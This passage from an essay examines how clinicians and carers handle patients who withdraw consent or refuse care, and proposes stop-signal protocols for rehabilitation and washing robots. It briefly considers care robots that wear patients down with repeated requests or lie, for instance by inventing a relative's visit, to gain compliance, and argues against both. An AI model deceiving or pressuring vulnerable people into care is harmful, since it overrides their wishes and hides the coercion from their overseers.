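The Department would let a practitioner continue against an objection only when life is at risk. The endoscopy guideline by Everett and colleagues would also allow it when stopping exposes the patient to serious harm. Like the Canadian exception, this one is best read narrowly, as covering the risk of bleeding from a half-finished cut but not the risk of a missed diagnosis.

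In *Withdrawing consent*, Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, advises Irish doctors to stop as soon as it is safe and then explain the consequences without implying coercion. Doctors should also tell patients that stopping will not compromise their care. This reassurance matters to anyone who fears annoying the person they depend on.

Irish and British advice differs on patients who lack capacity. Everett and colleagues accept that a doctor may sometimes continue in such a patient's best interests. In Ireland, Medical Protection tells doctors to comply when such a patient indicates that the procedure should stop because of pain or discomfort. The Irish rule is easier to follow in the moment, because the doctor does not have to judge capacity before stopping.

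Medical Protection illustrates its advice with the case of Mr D, who is having a colonoscopy to investigate bleeding. He finds it extremely uncomfortable and insists that it end, just as the surgeon sees a suspicious growth. The surgeon stops and explains the finding. Mr D then accepts more sedation so that the surgeon can continue and take a sample. He meant his request to stop, but changed his mind because he learned about the growth and could have more sedation.

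Before giving Mr D the extra sedation, the surgeon in the example could have asked him what the team should do if he told them to stop again. The sedation makes his next objection easier to discount, as happened to Mrs Connolly during her heart procedure.

### Endoscopy under sedation

British endoscopists mostly use conscious sedation, which leaves the patient drowsy but able to respond. The endoscopist holds the instrument, so in practice nobody else can stop the procedure. Everett and colleagues say the endoscopist should consider the views of every health professional in the room in difficult cases. They also recommend hand or arm signals, because a patient with a tube down the throat cannot speak.

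Pausing often does little harm and may give the clinician a chance to remove the cause of the pain. Much of the pain of colonoscopy comes from the tube forming a loop that stretches the bowel, or from too much air, and the endoscopist can straighten the tube or let air out. Stopping is harder once the endoscopist has begun to cut away a polyp, and the guideline gives this as a case where finishing may be justified if the patient lacks capacity or may lack it. If the endoscopist abandons the examination, the patient may have to spend another day emptying the bowel and wait longer for a diagnosis.

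After the pause, the patient may agree to continue if given reassurance or more pain relief. A patient who appears to have capacity, sedated or not, and clearly wants to end the procedure is entitled to have it stopped at once, unless stopping would be dangerous. Pain, panic and sedatives can all reduce capacity, which is hard to assess during a procedure. Everett and colleagues advise an endoscopist who is in doubt to assume that the patient probably has capacity and to stop as soon as it is safe.

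They also advise considering an end to the procedure when pain persists, even if the patient consents to carry on. Pain can be a sign of injury, and the patient's consent does not make an overstretched bowel any safer. The same applies when a robot stretches a patient's shoulder. If the robot ignores pain because the patient consented that morning, it loses information about whether the stretch is doing damage.

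The guideline is influential, since the English *Bowel cancer screening guidelines for colonoscopy* direct colonoscopists to it. But its advice on withdrawal of consent rests mainly on law and professional agreement. The group included a recommendation only if more than 80% of members supported it, and found only low-quality evidence for stopping when a patient objects.

### Dentistry and the agreed signal

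Dentists have a simpler method. They agree on a signal with the patient before starting, usually a raised hand. Dental Fear Central's *Feeling Powerless (Loss of Control)*, a page for anxious patients, also suggests a dog-training clicker. It says the signal means that the patient needs a break, is uncomfortable or is in pain. The dentist does not have to work out which before stopping.

A dentist can pause between bursts of drilling and lose only seconds, but pausing while placing a filling may let saliva spoil the work, and a patient who wants to go home with an open tooth will usually need a temporary filling first. A University of Sheffield form, on which patients write down their agreed signal, allows for this. A dentist who is at a key point and has to finish something should say how much longer it will take. The patient then knows when to expect the end, and it is harder for the dentist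 to keep saying "nearly done".

Dentists widely believe that such signals also reduce fear. Dental Protection tells dentists that the signal works even when patients never use it, presumably because knowing they could stop the drill comforts them. *The management of dental anxiety* (Newton, Asimakopoulou and colleagues, 2012) also describes stop signals as effective in dentistry and many other medical settings, but it cites only a 1982 conference paper and one exploratory clinical study, which is weak support for such a broad claim.

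There is better evidence that feeling powerless goes together with fear. *Improving Clinical Practice* reports two Australian surveys. Among 3,937 people, those who felt dental visits were uncontrollable were more likely to be very afraid. Among 1,084 people, that feeling predicted fear better than bad past experiences did. These surveys can't show that giving people control makes them less afraid, because fear may make people feel less in control.

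Weinstein, Raadal and colleagues (2003), in *A videotaped intervention to enhance child control and reduce anxiety*, tested whether a video could reduce fear of injections in 101 children aged seven to nine. Some watched a two-minute video in which a dentist explained what an injection would feel like and suggested raising a hand as a signal. The others watched two minutes about Disneyland. Fear of injections fell significantly in the first group but not in the second, and it fell most among the most frightened children. But the video combined the signal with an explanation, so either could have helped. The researchers also measured fear before and after the video, not how much an injection hurt.

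*Use of a handheld communication tool for children and youths* (Rotevatn, Paz and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, comes closer to what a robot would need. About half of its 121 dental patients, aged 6 to 25, received a soft device to squeeze. A light squeeze meant manageable discomfort and played a calm melody. A harder squeeze sped up the music, and the hardest set off an alarm that signalled the dentist to pause. Staff adjusted the levels to each patient's grip beforehand. The other patients had ordinary care, in which they could speak or raise a hand.

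Afterwards, patients rated communication from 1 to 10. In the simplest comparison, those with the device found it easier to speak up (median 10 against 9). The groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were that the dentist knew when they wanted to stop (median 10 in both) or understood how they felt.

Rotevatn and colleagues then adjusted for patients' starting confidence and reported gains of 2.10 to 2.54 points on all three questions. In their model, the gain shrinks as starting confidence rises, so these figures describe a patient who started at zero, which the scale does not include. On whether the dentist knew when to stop, the estimated gain is 2.10 − 0.23 × *b*, where *b* is the starting score. That is about 1.4 points for a patient who began at 3 and about a quarter of a point for one who began at 8, the median.

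So the device may help people who doubt that anyone will listen, but it makes little difference to others. The researchers recruited the ordinary-care group first, so changes over time could have affected the results. They did not measure pain or anxiety.

A larger trial, listed in the ISRCTN registry as *Can we use a guided self-help cognitive behavioural therapy intervention*, plans to test a self-help package that includes an agreed stop signal with 600 anxious children aged 8 to 16. In interviews for *Your Teeth, You Are in Control*, a 15-year-old described feeling in control because the dental staff would stop if asked, and a dentist thought that signing the agreement helped children trust it. Even a good result would not show how much the signal contributed, because the package contains much else. A stop signal is still worth having if it has no effect on pain, because patients can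 use it to tell the dentist what they want.

### Burn dressings and Dax Cowart

Changing the dressing on a large burn can hurt far more than dentistry, and the patient may face it every day for weeks. Nurses take off the old dressing, wash the wound, remove dead tissue and put on a new dressing. The nurse can stop the work, and so can the patient if the nurse listens. A short rest between steps is usually possible. A long one leaves raw tissue exposed and the patient cold, and the painkiller may wear off before the work is finished. The work can therefore stop safely once the wound is covered, even if some cleaning has to wait. The team can then offer stronger pain relief, let the patient peel off the next dressing, or do the next change under anaesthetic.

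Each of these options assumes that the patient wants the treatment to continue in some form, but Dax Cowart did not. In the summer of 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. Cowart, who was 25, lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. He asked repeatedly for treatment to stop so that he could die, but his doctors continued, with his mother's permission. The treatment included regular baths in disinfectant, which he found excruciating, and he thought his pain relief was wholly inadequate.

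The psychiatrist Robert White examined Cowart in 1974, found him competent, and filmed him explaining his wishes in *Please Let Me Die*. By White's account, Cowart agreed to surgery on his hands once it was clear that a refusal would be respected. With that control, he could accept one operation without giving up his say in later decisions. His agreement does not mean that his earlier refusals were misunderstandings.

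Cowart survived, became a lawyer and married. In *Confronting Death*, a dialogue with the law professor Robert Burt published in 1998, he said he was glad to be alive but that the doctors should still have let him refuse treatment. Many people took his later happiness as proof that the doctors had been right, but he did not think it justified forcing the treatment on him.

His doctors' defenders make the serious point that a person in the first weeks after such an injury may be unable to imagine a life worth living with blindness and damaged hands, and that death cannot be reversed if the person is wrong about this. Burt thought doctors could reasonably insist on talking for some time before giving way. But if the baths continue during the talks, the patient is still undergoing the treatment in dispute. Insisting on talks is much easier to defend if the painful part of the treatment stops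 in the meantime, or if the team first brings the pain under control.

Later gratitude is also poor evidence for overriding people in general. Patients who died after doctors respected their refusals cannot report regret or relief. Those who were treated against their will and survived may have adapted to a life they would reasonably have declined, and some, like Cowart, are glad to be alive but still object to the forced treatment. A care robot company could easily make the same mistake on a small scale by counting a patient's satisfaction after a completed session as approval of the robot's decision to continue after the patient said "stop".

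### When fear or pain removes capacity

White's finding mattered because doctors who think a patient is too distressed to decide have a lawful reason to go on. The leading English case is *Re MB*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1997. MB was 40 weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first, which put it at serious risk in a vaginal birth. She agreed to a caesarean but had a phobia of needles. Several times she accepted the plan and then refused when the anaesthetic was about to begin. She agreed to have the anaesthetic through a mask, then refused that too.

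A judge authorised the doctors to proceed, and the Court of Appeal dismissed MB's appeal during the night. She then cooperated, and the doctors delivered a healthy baby by caesarean the next morning.

The court held that a competent woman may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she or her baby may die as a result. Pain, shock, tiredness and drugs can temporarily take away capacity, but only if they completely remove the ability to decide. Fear can be a good reason for refusing an operation, but it too can take away capacity if it leaves the person unable to decide. According to the psychiatric evidence, MB could think of nothing but the needle at the critical moment.

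The reasoning in MB's case does not extend to a shoulder patient who says "stop, it's not worth it." Such a patient wants to move the arm again, as MB wanted the caesarean, and cannot bear the step that leads there. But MB's case depended on evidence that she could not weigh that step against the result at all when the needle came near. The shoulder patient is weighing the two, and people often decide that a result they want isn't worth what they must go through to get it.

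Some pain probably does overwhelm the ability to decide, and a patient at the worst point of a stretch might be unable to consider how the shoulder will be next month. That is a reason to pause, because the machine is causing the pain and the patient can usually think again within a minute or so after it lets go. The robot does not need to determine whether pain has removed capacity, since it should pause either way. Everett and colleagues reason similarly about endoscopy, advising delay before the procedure if a patient may regain capacity and waiting is safe.

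The question of capacity is harder to avoid when pausing treatment is dangerous, as it was for MB's baby. It also remains when the patient is still in pain after treatment stops, as a burned patient is. Even then, finding that the patient lacks capacity means only that someone must decide in the patient's best interests, which include not being held down.

### Stretching a stiff joint

Physiotherapy is the easiest of these practices to interrupt. The therapist is holding the limb, so they can feel it tighten and let go, and the patient can usually speak. Lowering a shoulder for two minutes delays the exercise by only two minutes. The therapist may then try a smaller movement, a different exercise or a painkiller before the next session.

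How much a patient loses by ending a session altogether depends on how much good the stretching does, and for stroke patients this seems to be less than many people assume. In the Cochrane review *Stretch for the treatment and prevention of contractures*, Harvey and colleagues (2017) pooled trials of stretching for joints that had stiffened or were at risk of stiffening. In people with neurological conditions such as stroke, stretching added about two degrees of movement in the short term, too little to matter to most patients. The trials covered programmes of less than seven months, so a longer one might do more, and an individual may respond better than the average. Still, a robot that refuses to let go would be forcing pain on someone without good evidence of a worthwhile benefit.

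Pulling on a stroke patient's shoulder can also cause harm. In *Shoulder pain in hemiplegia*, Kumar and colleagues (1990) compared three kinds of exercise in 28 patients. Pain developed in 8% of those whose therapist moved the arm and 62% of those who raised it with an overhead pulley. The groups were very small, but the gap is large. A pulley applies force without sensing how the joint responds, and a badly designed robot would do the same.

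Some existing devices let the patient stop or limit the movement. Continuous passive motion machines, which slowly bend and straighten a knee after surgery, commonly have a hand-held switch that stops them. With some stretching splints, the patient turns a knob to set how far the joint goes. Ibrahim and colleagues (2014) tested one such splint in a randomised trial of 60 people with frozen shoulder, a painful stiffening of the joint that is usually unrelated to stroke. People who used the splint and had physiotherapy gained more movement than those who had physiotherapy alone. They also did more stretching, so the trial cannot show that being in control made the difference. It does suggest that patients who set their own limit will stretch far enough to benefit.

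Robots more often adjust the force themselves. Selles and colleagues (2005) tried a motorised ankle stretcher on ten stroke patients for four weeks. The device slowed as the joint resisted and stopped at a preset limit. Movement and walking speed improved, but there was no comparison group. Such a limit protects the tissue, but a patient may want to stop well before reaching it. Neither study compared a machine that the patient can halt with one that only the therapist can halt, so it remains unclear whether giving the patient control reduces pain.

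### A protocol for the shoulder

The stroke patient and the physiotherapist can settle most of this before the arm moves. Suppose the plan is five one-minute stretches. The physiotherapist explains what the patient should feel, such as a strong pull, and should not feel, such as a sharp pain or tingling in the hand. They then agree on three signals, which the patient can give by speaking or by using a squeeze grip and a separate button in the unaffected hand.

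| Signal | What the robot does | What has to happen before it continues |
|---|---|---|
| "Ease off", or a light squeeze | Reduces the stretch until the patient releases the grip, and holds there | Nothing, though it increases the stretch again only if the patient asks |
| "Pause", or a hard squeeze | Returns the arm to a supported resting position and keeps still | One neutral question and a clear yes |
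| "End", or the button | Returns the arm to rest and closes the session | The patient starts a new session |

The squeeze grip resembles the Norwegian dental device but adds a signal for ending the treatment. The shoulder session can end at any point once the arm is supported, whereas a half-drilled tooth needs more work before the patient can leave.

People in pain can forget the agreed codes, so the robot also needs a rule for other words and sounds. It treats a groan as "ease off" and a spoken "stop" as "pause", because pausing lowers the arm at once without assuming the patient wants to end the session. Patients who want "stop" to end the session can choose that beforehand. If the patient feels sharp pain or tingling, the robot ends the stretch whatever the patient has agreed to, and the physiotherapist has to check the shoulder before the next session.

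Suppose the patient says "stop" forty seconds into the third stretch. The robot lowers the arm, waits for a minute and asks, "Would you like to carry on, have a gentler stretch, or finish for today?" If the patient chooses the gentler stretch, the robot starts again at a lower setting. If the patient says nothing, the arm stays where it is.

The robot should ask only once per pause whether to continue, and a second pause should end the session unless the patient asks to go on, because repeated questions wear people down. If a patient who wants to stop has a one-in-five chance of giving in each time the robot asks, the chance of at least one yes after five requests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but any machine that keeps asking until the patient says yes will get a yes from many people who meant no. The same limit should apply to a human carer in the room,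 since otherwise limiting the robot achieves little.

Some patients know that they give up early and would like somebody to talk them through the last twenty seconds. They can agree to this in advance by choosing a second question, or a countdown after "ease off". Telling the robot to ignore "end", however, would be a self-binding directive, which needs a much stronger justification.

A stroke can impair speech or awareness of one side of the body, and some patients say "yes" when they mean "no". The physiotherapist should therefore have the patient practise every signal with the arm at rest. If the patient cannot use the signals reliably, a person should be present during the stretching.

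Patients might press the button at the worst moment every day and get nothing from the treatment. If a patient ends three sessions early in a week, the robot should report this to the physiotherapist, who can offer better pain relief or a gentler plan, or ask whether the stretching is worth continuing. The robot should not try harder to persuade the patient to continue. A patient who regrets pressing the button can start again five minutes later, having lost very little. During a burn dressing change, the robot would have to cover the wound before stopping, and the patient would need to know how long that takes before the dressing came off.

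## Refusals of washing, medicine and food in dementia care

The stroke patient can agree on signals before the arm moves and explain a "stop" afterwards, but the woman with dementia may forget a signal within minutes and be unable to say what she objects to. Her carers have to work out what is wrong while she is still wet from the wash.

Nurses and researchers call behaviour like hers resistance to care, or refusal of care. It includes saying "no", turning away, clamping the jaw shut, stiffening, gripping a rail and hitting out. These labels reflect the carer's point of view. According to *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, the person with dementia may see what professionals call aggression as anger or frustration.

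### How often people refuse, and why

Most people with advanced dementia refuse care at some point. *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022) asked carers in England whether they had seen any of 13 kinds of refusal during personal care in the past month. Carers reported at least one for 88 of 129 people (68%), made up of 22 of the 24 care-home residents and 66 of the 105 people looked after by family. But the number of kinds of refusal did not clearly differ between the two settings. People refused more if they were more agitated or could do less for themselves, perhaps because needing more handling gives them more to object to.

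The same research group filmed 26 care sessions for *Nurturing Attentiveness* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) and saw refusals in 32% of the five-minute stretches they analysed. This figure probably underestimates refusals of intimate care, because they did not film bathing or toileting and let carers choose activities that the person was unlikely to mind.

Bathing causes the most trouble. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) reports that 20% to 40% of nursing-home residents with dementia become aggressive or agitated while bathing, and many remain upset for hours. Residents also resist mouth care. *Decision-Making concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Older Individuals with Dementia* cites a survey in which 97% of 86 Swedish nursing-home professionals had met such resistance. That figure includes anyone who had met it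 in even one resident, so it doesn't measure how many residents resist.

People with dementia refuse care for many reasons, and carers can remove some of them. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) drew on 71 sources and 15 interviews. A person may be in pain, hungry or depressed, or may not recognise the carer or understand what the carer is doing. Carers also provoke refusals by moving too fast, not listening, or talking to an adult like a small child. A cold room or a hard spray of water can be enough to cause a refusal. If a woman in the bath cannot identify what has undressed her and is touching her, pushing it away is a sensible response.

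Other refusals have little to do with confusion. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren, 2017) notes that people with mild dementia often understand a suggestion well enough and dislike it for good reasons.

Even trained observers can disagree about whether someone is protesting. In a study by Gozalo and colleagues, observers scored residents' behaviour during baths. They agreed closely on whether a resident had grabbed the carer (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on whether a resident was calling for help or protesting was only 0.27, partly because some observers counted the same sound as yelling. An AI trained on such records would learn these disagreements too.

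### Changing the wash first

If cold, pain or haste causes the refusal, the carer can change how they wash the person instead of using force. American researchers developed two ways to do this in the 1990s and taught them in a training programme, *Bathing Without a Battle*. In person-centred showering, the carer adapts the shower to the resident, for example by keeping her covered and washing her hair on another day. In a towel bath, the resident stays in bed under a large, warm, damp towel, and the carer washes her through it with no-rinse soap.

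Sloane and colleagues compared person-centred showering and towel baths with usual care in a randomised trial in 15 nursing homes, published in 2004. Gozalo and colleagues report that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with person-centred showering and 60% with towel baths. It fell by 7% in the comparison group, which could have been chance.

Those percentages compare each group with its own earlier baths. *Dementia* (2017), from England's health guidance body NICE, compares the groups with each other, and the results look less decisive. The 25 residents who had the adapted showers committed 0.94 fewer aggressive acts per 15 minutes than the 24 who had usual care (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.75). They also showed less discomfort. But the share of bath time with any agitation or aggression was only 9 percentage points lower, with an interval from 23 points lower to 6 points higher. For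 towel baths, the drop was 11 points, and the interval again included no effect. NICE rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

Gozalo and colleagues tested the programme under more ordinary conditions. They trained a few staff in each of six New York nursing homes, who then trained their colleagues, and observed 240 residents with dementia. Among the 116 residents followed throughout, verbal protest and abuse fell from 19.7% of bath time to 16.4%. Physical aggression fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Baths became about a minute and a half shorter. Among the 101 residents with full medication records, the number taking antipsychotic drugs fell from 29 to 20. This is useful because homes sometimes use these drugs to subdue people who resist.

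So the method of washing matters, but in ordinary homes most of the protest remained. The wider evidence is also weak. According to *What is the evidence for physical interventions*, an earlier review of ways to reduce resistance found a high risk of bias in all 19 of its studies.

The usual ways of washing people often leave them dirty, which is what a manager might worry gentler washing would do. For *Not as simple as it seems*, observers watched 50 bed baths and 50 showers in eight nursing homes. Staff failed to properly clean each part of the body the observers checked at least 88% of the time, and showers did not reliably clean better than bed baths. A carer who forces a shower on a struggling resident may therefore upset her badly without getting her clean.

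In *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) object to the programme's aim, arguing that its training video treats cleanliness as non-negotiable and refusal as a problem for staff to solve, so that persuasion becomes normal and washing is always the expected outcome. This criticism is fair for the weekly shower, which many people could skip without harm, but less convincing when a person has soiled herself, because urine and faeces damage skin. Staff can also be too willing to accept refusals. A home nurse interviewed for *Autonomy conquers all* described a patient who had not showered for months before she let the nurses help.

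### One refused wash under the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 determines what the carers may do if the woman still says no after they have warmed the room and offered a towel bath.

When a woman with dementia has soiled herself and refuses a wash, her carers must start by assuming that she has capacity. To decide about the wash, she needs to understand only that she has soiled herself, that washing will clean her, and that her skin may become sore if she stays as she is. She must also remember these facts for long enough to decide, weigh them, and communicate a choice. She lacks capacity if a disorder of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of these things. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor an unwise choice proves that she lacks it. If she says "I know, I'll do it after lunch", she may well have capacity, and the carers should come back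 after lunch.

As part of the assessment, carers must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they may conclude that she is unable to. A carer might put in her hearing aid, show her the sponge and the stained skirt, and ask in short sentences whether she would like to be clean. She may answer a familiar carer differently from a stranger, and her answer to the same carer may change an hour after a dose of painkiller. A robot that just announces "it is time for your hygiene routine" and records a refusal has not given her this help.

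If she cannot make the decision even with help, the carers have to act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, encourage her to take part in the decision, and consult people such as her daughter where practicable. They also have to consider whether she might be able to decide later. If she is usually clearer in the afternoon and the wash can wait, they should leave it until then. Her lifelong strictness about cleanliness is a reason to wash her, and her fear is a reason not to. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to weigh the two.

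According to the official notes on section 5, a carer who has taken these steps is protected from prosecution and from civil claims such as battery for a qualifying act of care. But section 6 adds two conditions if the carer restrains her. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

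Restraint here covers using or threatening force to do something the person resists, and restricting her movement even if she does not resist. Holding her wrist while a colleague uses the sponge is restraint, and so is a robot arm that keeps her on the shower chair. The official notes on section 6 also give sedating a person to treat them as an example.

Section 6 requires a risk of harm to her, so a smell that bothers other residents does not satisfy it. Missing a routine shower is unlikely to satisfy it either. Faeces on broken skin may well do so, because infection is then likely and serious. Even so, the Act requires carers to consider whether they can achieve the same result in a less restrictive way. If they could clean her with a warm cloth after waiting ten minutes, holding her down is not necessary.

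These rules were written for human caregivers. The protection depends on what somebody reasonably believed, which makes it difficult to apply when a machine washes her with no caregiver present. A manager who set the machine's rules in March probably cannot claim to have had a reasonable belief about a refusal in June.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Section 6 still governs restraint. The biggest recent change concerns deprivation of liberty, which roughly means confining a person who has not validly agreed to it. Sections 5 and 6 do not authorise this, so a care home needs separate permission. Under the Supreme Court's *Cheshire West* decision of 2014, a home needed that permission for a person without capacity if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, even if she seemed content. *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), from Mental Capacity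 Law and Policy, reports that seven judges unanimously overruled that decision on 2 June 2026.

Courts now look at a person's whole situation. *UK Supreme Court on Deprivation Of Liberty* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 4PB, highlights the Supreme Court's finding that someone who lacks legal capacity to decide about care may still understand it well enough to give valid consent for this purpose. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

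The ruling may make a woman's protests more important as evidence, although it does not decide whether a carer may hold her wrist during a single wash. *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports an October case in which a person's objections to a curfew helped to show a deprivation of liberty. The law is still unsettled, and most decisions so far depend on their own facts, as *Post- AGNI case tracker* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) notes. If courts continue to take the October approach, a robot that distracts or deceives a resident until she stops protesting could also remove evidence that she needs legal protection.

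The Act's main code of practice dates from 2007, and the government has never updated it, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. In October 2025, ministers announced a consultation on the Liberty Protection Safeguards, a planned replacement for the current system of authorising deprivations of liberty.

### The Dutch Care and Coercion Act

The Netherlands applies more of its safeguards before carers override a refusal. Its Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020, covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability. Under the Act's "no, unless" principle, carers may give care that the person resists only to prevent serious harm, and only if no voluntary alternative remains.

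Outside emergencies, the professional in charge must discuss alternatives with a colleague from another discipline before staff write involuntary care into a care plan, and a specialist officer reviews the plan. Permission initially lasts up to three months. To extend it, staff must bring in people who were not involved before, and eventually someone from outside the organisation.

Both laws treat force as a last resort, but English law lets the carer in the bathroom act on a reasonable belief, which usually nobody examines unless someone complains. Dutch law requires colleagues to consider the matter beforehand. It also covers serious harm to other people, while section 6 of the English Act covers only harm to the person under restraint.

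The English approach suits a sudden accident, when there is no time for a meeting. The Dutch approach is a better model for an AI caregiver that will meet the same refusal every morning, because it stops a care home from approving force once and then using it routinely. Its weakness is that carers may avoid the paperwork by not recording mild acts, such as pushing away a sponge, as resistance.

### From accepting a "no" to using force

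Carers have many options between leaving a person alone and holding her down. Nordgren starts with accepting the "no", then lists eight ways to influence someone who has refused, roughly in order of increasing pressure. The table applies them to the wash, with the first three in one row.

| Response | In the bathroom | When Nordgren would consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the "no" | Cover her and come back later | By default |
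| Explain, rephrase or give reasons | "This will stop your skin getting sore" | At any stage, and often enough in mild dementia |
| Nudge | "The towels are lovely and warm" | At any stage |
| Offer a reward | Ice cream afterwards | In mild or moderate dementia, if she can easily refuse it |
| Appeal to authority | "Doctor's orders" | In some more advanced cases |
| Deceive | "Your daughter wants you ready for her visit", when no visit is planned | Probably never in mild dementia |
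| Use force | Hold her hands while a carer cleans her | As a last resort, for urgent and essential care in the most advanced dementia |

The order is useful, but some of the categories are doubtful. Nordgren treats rephrasing as free of pressure and gives the example "This is just a test, don't you want to try?" If the carer intends to give a full shower, that is a lie. "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" is a leading question, and a person with a poor memory cannot check it. If designers classed such phrases as "explaining", their robot would manipulate people, and anyone reading its logs would see only polite conversation.

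Carers also use milder tricks that formal rules hardly mention. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) recounts how researchers in Norwegian nursing homes saw staff show residents photographs to distract them during washing, make them offers, threaten to send them back to their rooms, and seat them in chairs too deep to get out of. Looking at photographs may make a wash more pleasant. Using the deep chair is restraint under the English Act, even if nobody touches the resident.

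Coming back later is one of the best-supported gentle responses, and Backhouse and colleagues also recommend stopping when the person asks. But a robot that returns every five minutes with the same request could wear her down, as repeated questions could wear down the shoulder patient. It is fair to try again if something has changed, such as the time, the carer or the kind of wash, or if her pain has eased.

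Staff do not apply these responses consistently. Some carers interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators Concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals with Dementia* would use restraint to change an incontinence pad but not to brush teeth. That difference may be justified, because soiled skin breaks down faster than unbrushed teeth decay. But carers often gave up on brushing without trying again later.

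### Hidden medicine, refused meals and white lies

Pills are easy to hide, which tempts carers to deceive. Nordgren regards crumbling tablets into food as close to coercion, since the person has agreed to a meal and not to a drug. In the 2016 English case *AG v BMBC*, a judge said that covert medication should be exceptional. It requires a written plan, regular reviews, and a best-interests decision that involves health professionals and family.

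The carers should first ask whether she needs the drug at all. A doctor may be able to stop a tablet that lowers her cholesterol, whereas missed epilepsy tablets could soon cause a seizure. She might accept a liquid or a patch. If hiding the drug is still the only option, a pharmacist has to confirm that it is safe to crush, because some tablets release a dangerous dose when broken. She might also taste the drug and stop trusting her food, so a robot that stirred tablets into her porridge each morning could lead her to refuse breakfast as well.

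Carers cannot safely force a person with dementia to eat, because she may choke. If she closes her mouth or turns her head, a feeding robot should therefore accept that she has refused that spoonful. It can wait, offer something else or let her hold the spoon. If she keeps refusing, better persuasion by the robot would only delay finding the cause. Someone needs to check for a sore mouth, trouble swallowing, depression or an illness that is reducing her appetite, and consider whether she is dying.

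These refusals are hard to study from the patient's side. The Dutch study *Navigating resistive behavior that adversely affects the intake of food and fluids* obtained consent in five of 16 eligible cases and interviewed 11 professionals and five relatives, but only one person with dementia.

White lies are harder to judge, because some comfort the person and others take a decision away from her. Cox and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a dead parent and is told that the parent will come tomorrow. The lie may spare her from grieving again, and it isn't used to make her do anything. But if a carer says "your mother is coming, so let's get you washed", the carer is using the same lie to get her undressed.

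A robot only needs to speak convincingly to lie, and current language models do. It could invent a visit from the daughter, or even imitate her voice. Nordgren thought that deception by robots would not work in the near future because they did not look or behave enough like people, but these lies don't require the robot to pass for human. Cox and colleagues point out that a particular lie becomes less effective when repeated, so a robot that relied on lies would need the freedom to keep inventing new ones.

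English law gives designers a poor incentive because it could make a robot that tricks people easier to justify than one that holds them, even though people can at least see and resist being held. Force must meet the extra conditions in section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act. A spoken lie must be in the person's best interests but usually does not have to meet those conditions, because the Act defines restraint in terms of force and restricted movement. A sensible rule would let a robot change the subject or leave a false belief uncorrected to avoid distress, but never say something false to get someone to accept care.

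### When the machine itself gives the care

Nordgren argues that carers should press technology on people less readily than a meal or a shower, because food and washing are essential and most devices are useful extras. Money also complicates the judgment, because the person may have to pay for the device and institutions may want it to save on staff. It also matters a great deal whether there is an alternative. Nordgren doubts carers could justify hiding a GPS tracker in someone's shoe, because a relative or carer could walk with the person instead.

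But Nordgren makes an exception for people with severe dementia who fall often and cannot press an alarm button. For them a fall detector may be essential, and in some cases even deception might be justified. So the strength of the argument depends on what the person would lose without the device and what else could protect her.

The argument can still apply to a washing robot, even though washing is on Nordgren's list of essential care, because the woman in the bath may be refusing the machine rather than the wash. The home can find out by sending a carer. If she lets the carer wash her, she needed a wash but not the robot, so her hygiene is no reason to insist on the robot. If she refuses the carer too, the home has to deal with a refusal of washing, and a machine she does not understand is unlikely to help. Some people may prefer a machine to a stranger's hands, and offering them one could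 prevent a refusal, but this does not justify insisting on it.

The decision is harder when no carer can come, because the choice may then be between a robot's wash and no wash. Staff shortages make this a realistic prospect. A care home that cut its night staff after buying the robot caused its own shortage and should not be able to use it to excuse force. When a woman lives alone, the shortage may be nobody's fault. Even then, waiting an hour or two for a person is usually less harmful than having a machine hold her while she is frightened and nobody is there to see that something has gone wrong. While she waits, the robot can keep her warm, play music she likes and offer her a cloth.

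### Working through the wash

When the woman pushes the sponge away and says "no", the robot stops washing at once, keeps her steady if she is standing, and covers her with a warm towel. It says "I've stopped" and calls a carer. As in the shoulder case, it does not assess her capacity before pausing.

When a woman with dementia refuses a wash, the carer looks for the cause. The water may have gone cold, or her hip may hurt when someone touches it. If she is in pain, the carer treats the pain before trying again. If the robot frightens her, the carer moves it out of sight.

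The carer then makes the task smaller. Training material from the University of Iowa (2023) suggests asking what a wash is for, what form it should take and how often the person needs it. Today the purpose is to get faeces off her skin, which takes a warm cloth and a few minutes. Her hair and back can wait another day. The carer gives her the cloth, asks whether she would like to do it herself, and explains in a sentence that her skin will get sore if it isn't cleaned. If she can understand this and still chooses to wait, the decision is hers.

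Suppose she cannot follow it and pushes the cloth away too. The carer puts a clean pad under her and comes back in twenty minutes with a colleague she likes. A nurse who knows the state of her skin should have set a limit in advance for how long she can safely stay soiled. The limit might be an hour or two if her skin is healthy and much less if it is broken. Setting it beforehand stops a hurried carer from deciding that everything is urgent and a cautious one from putting off the wash all day.

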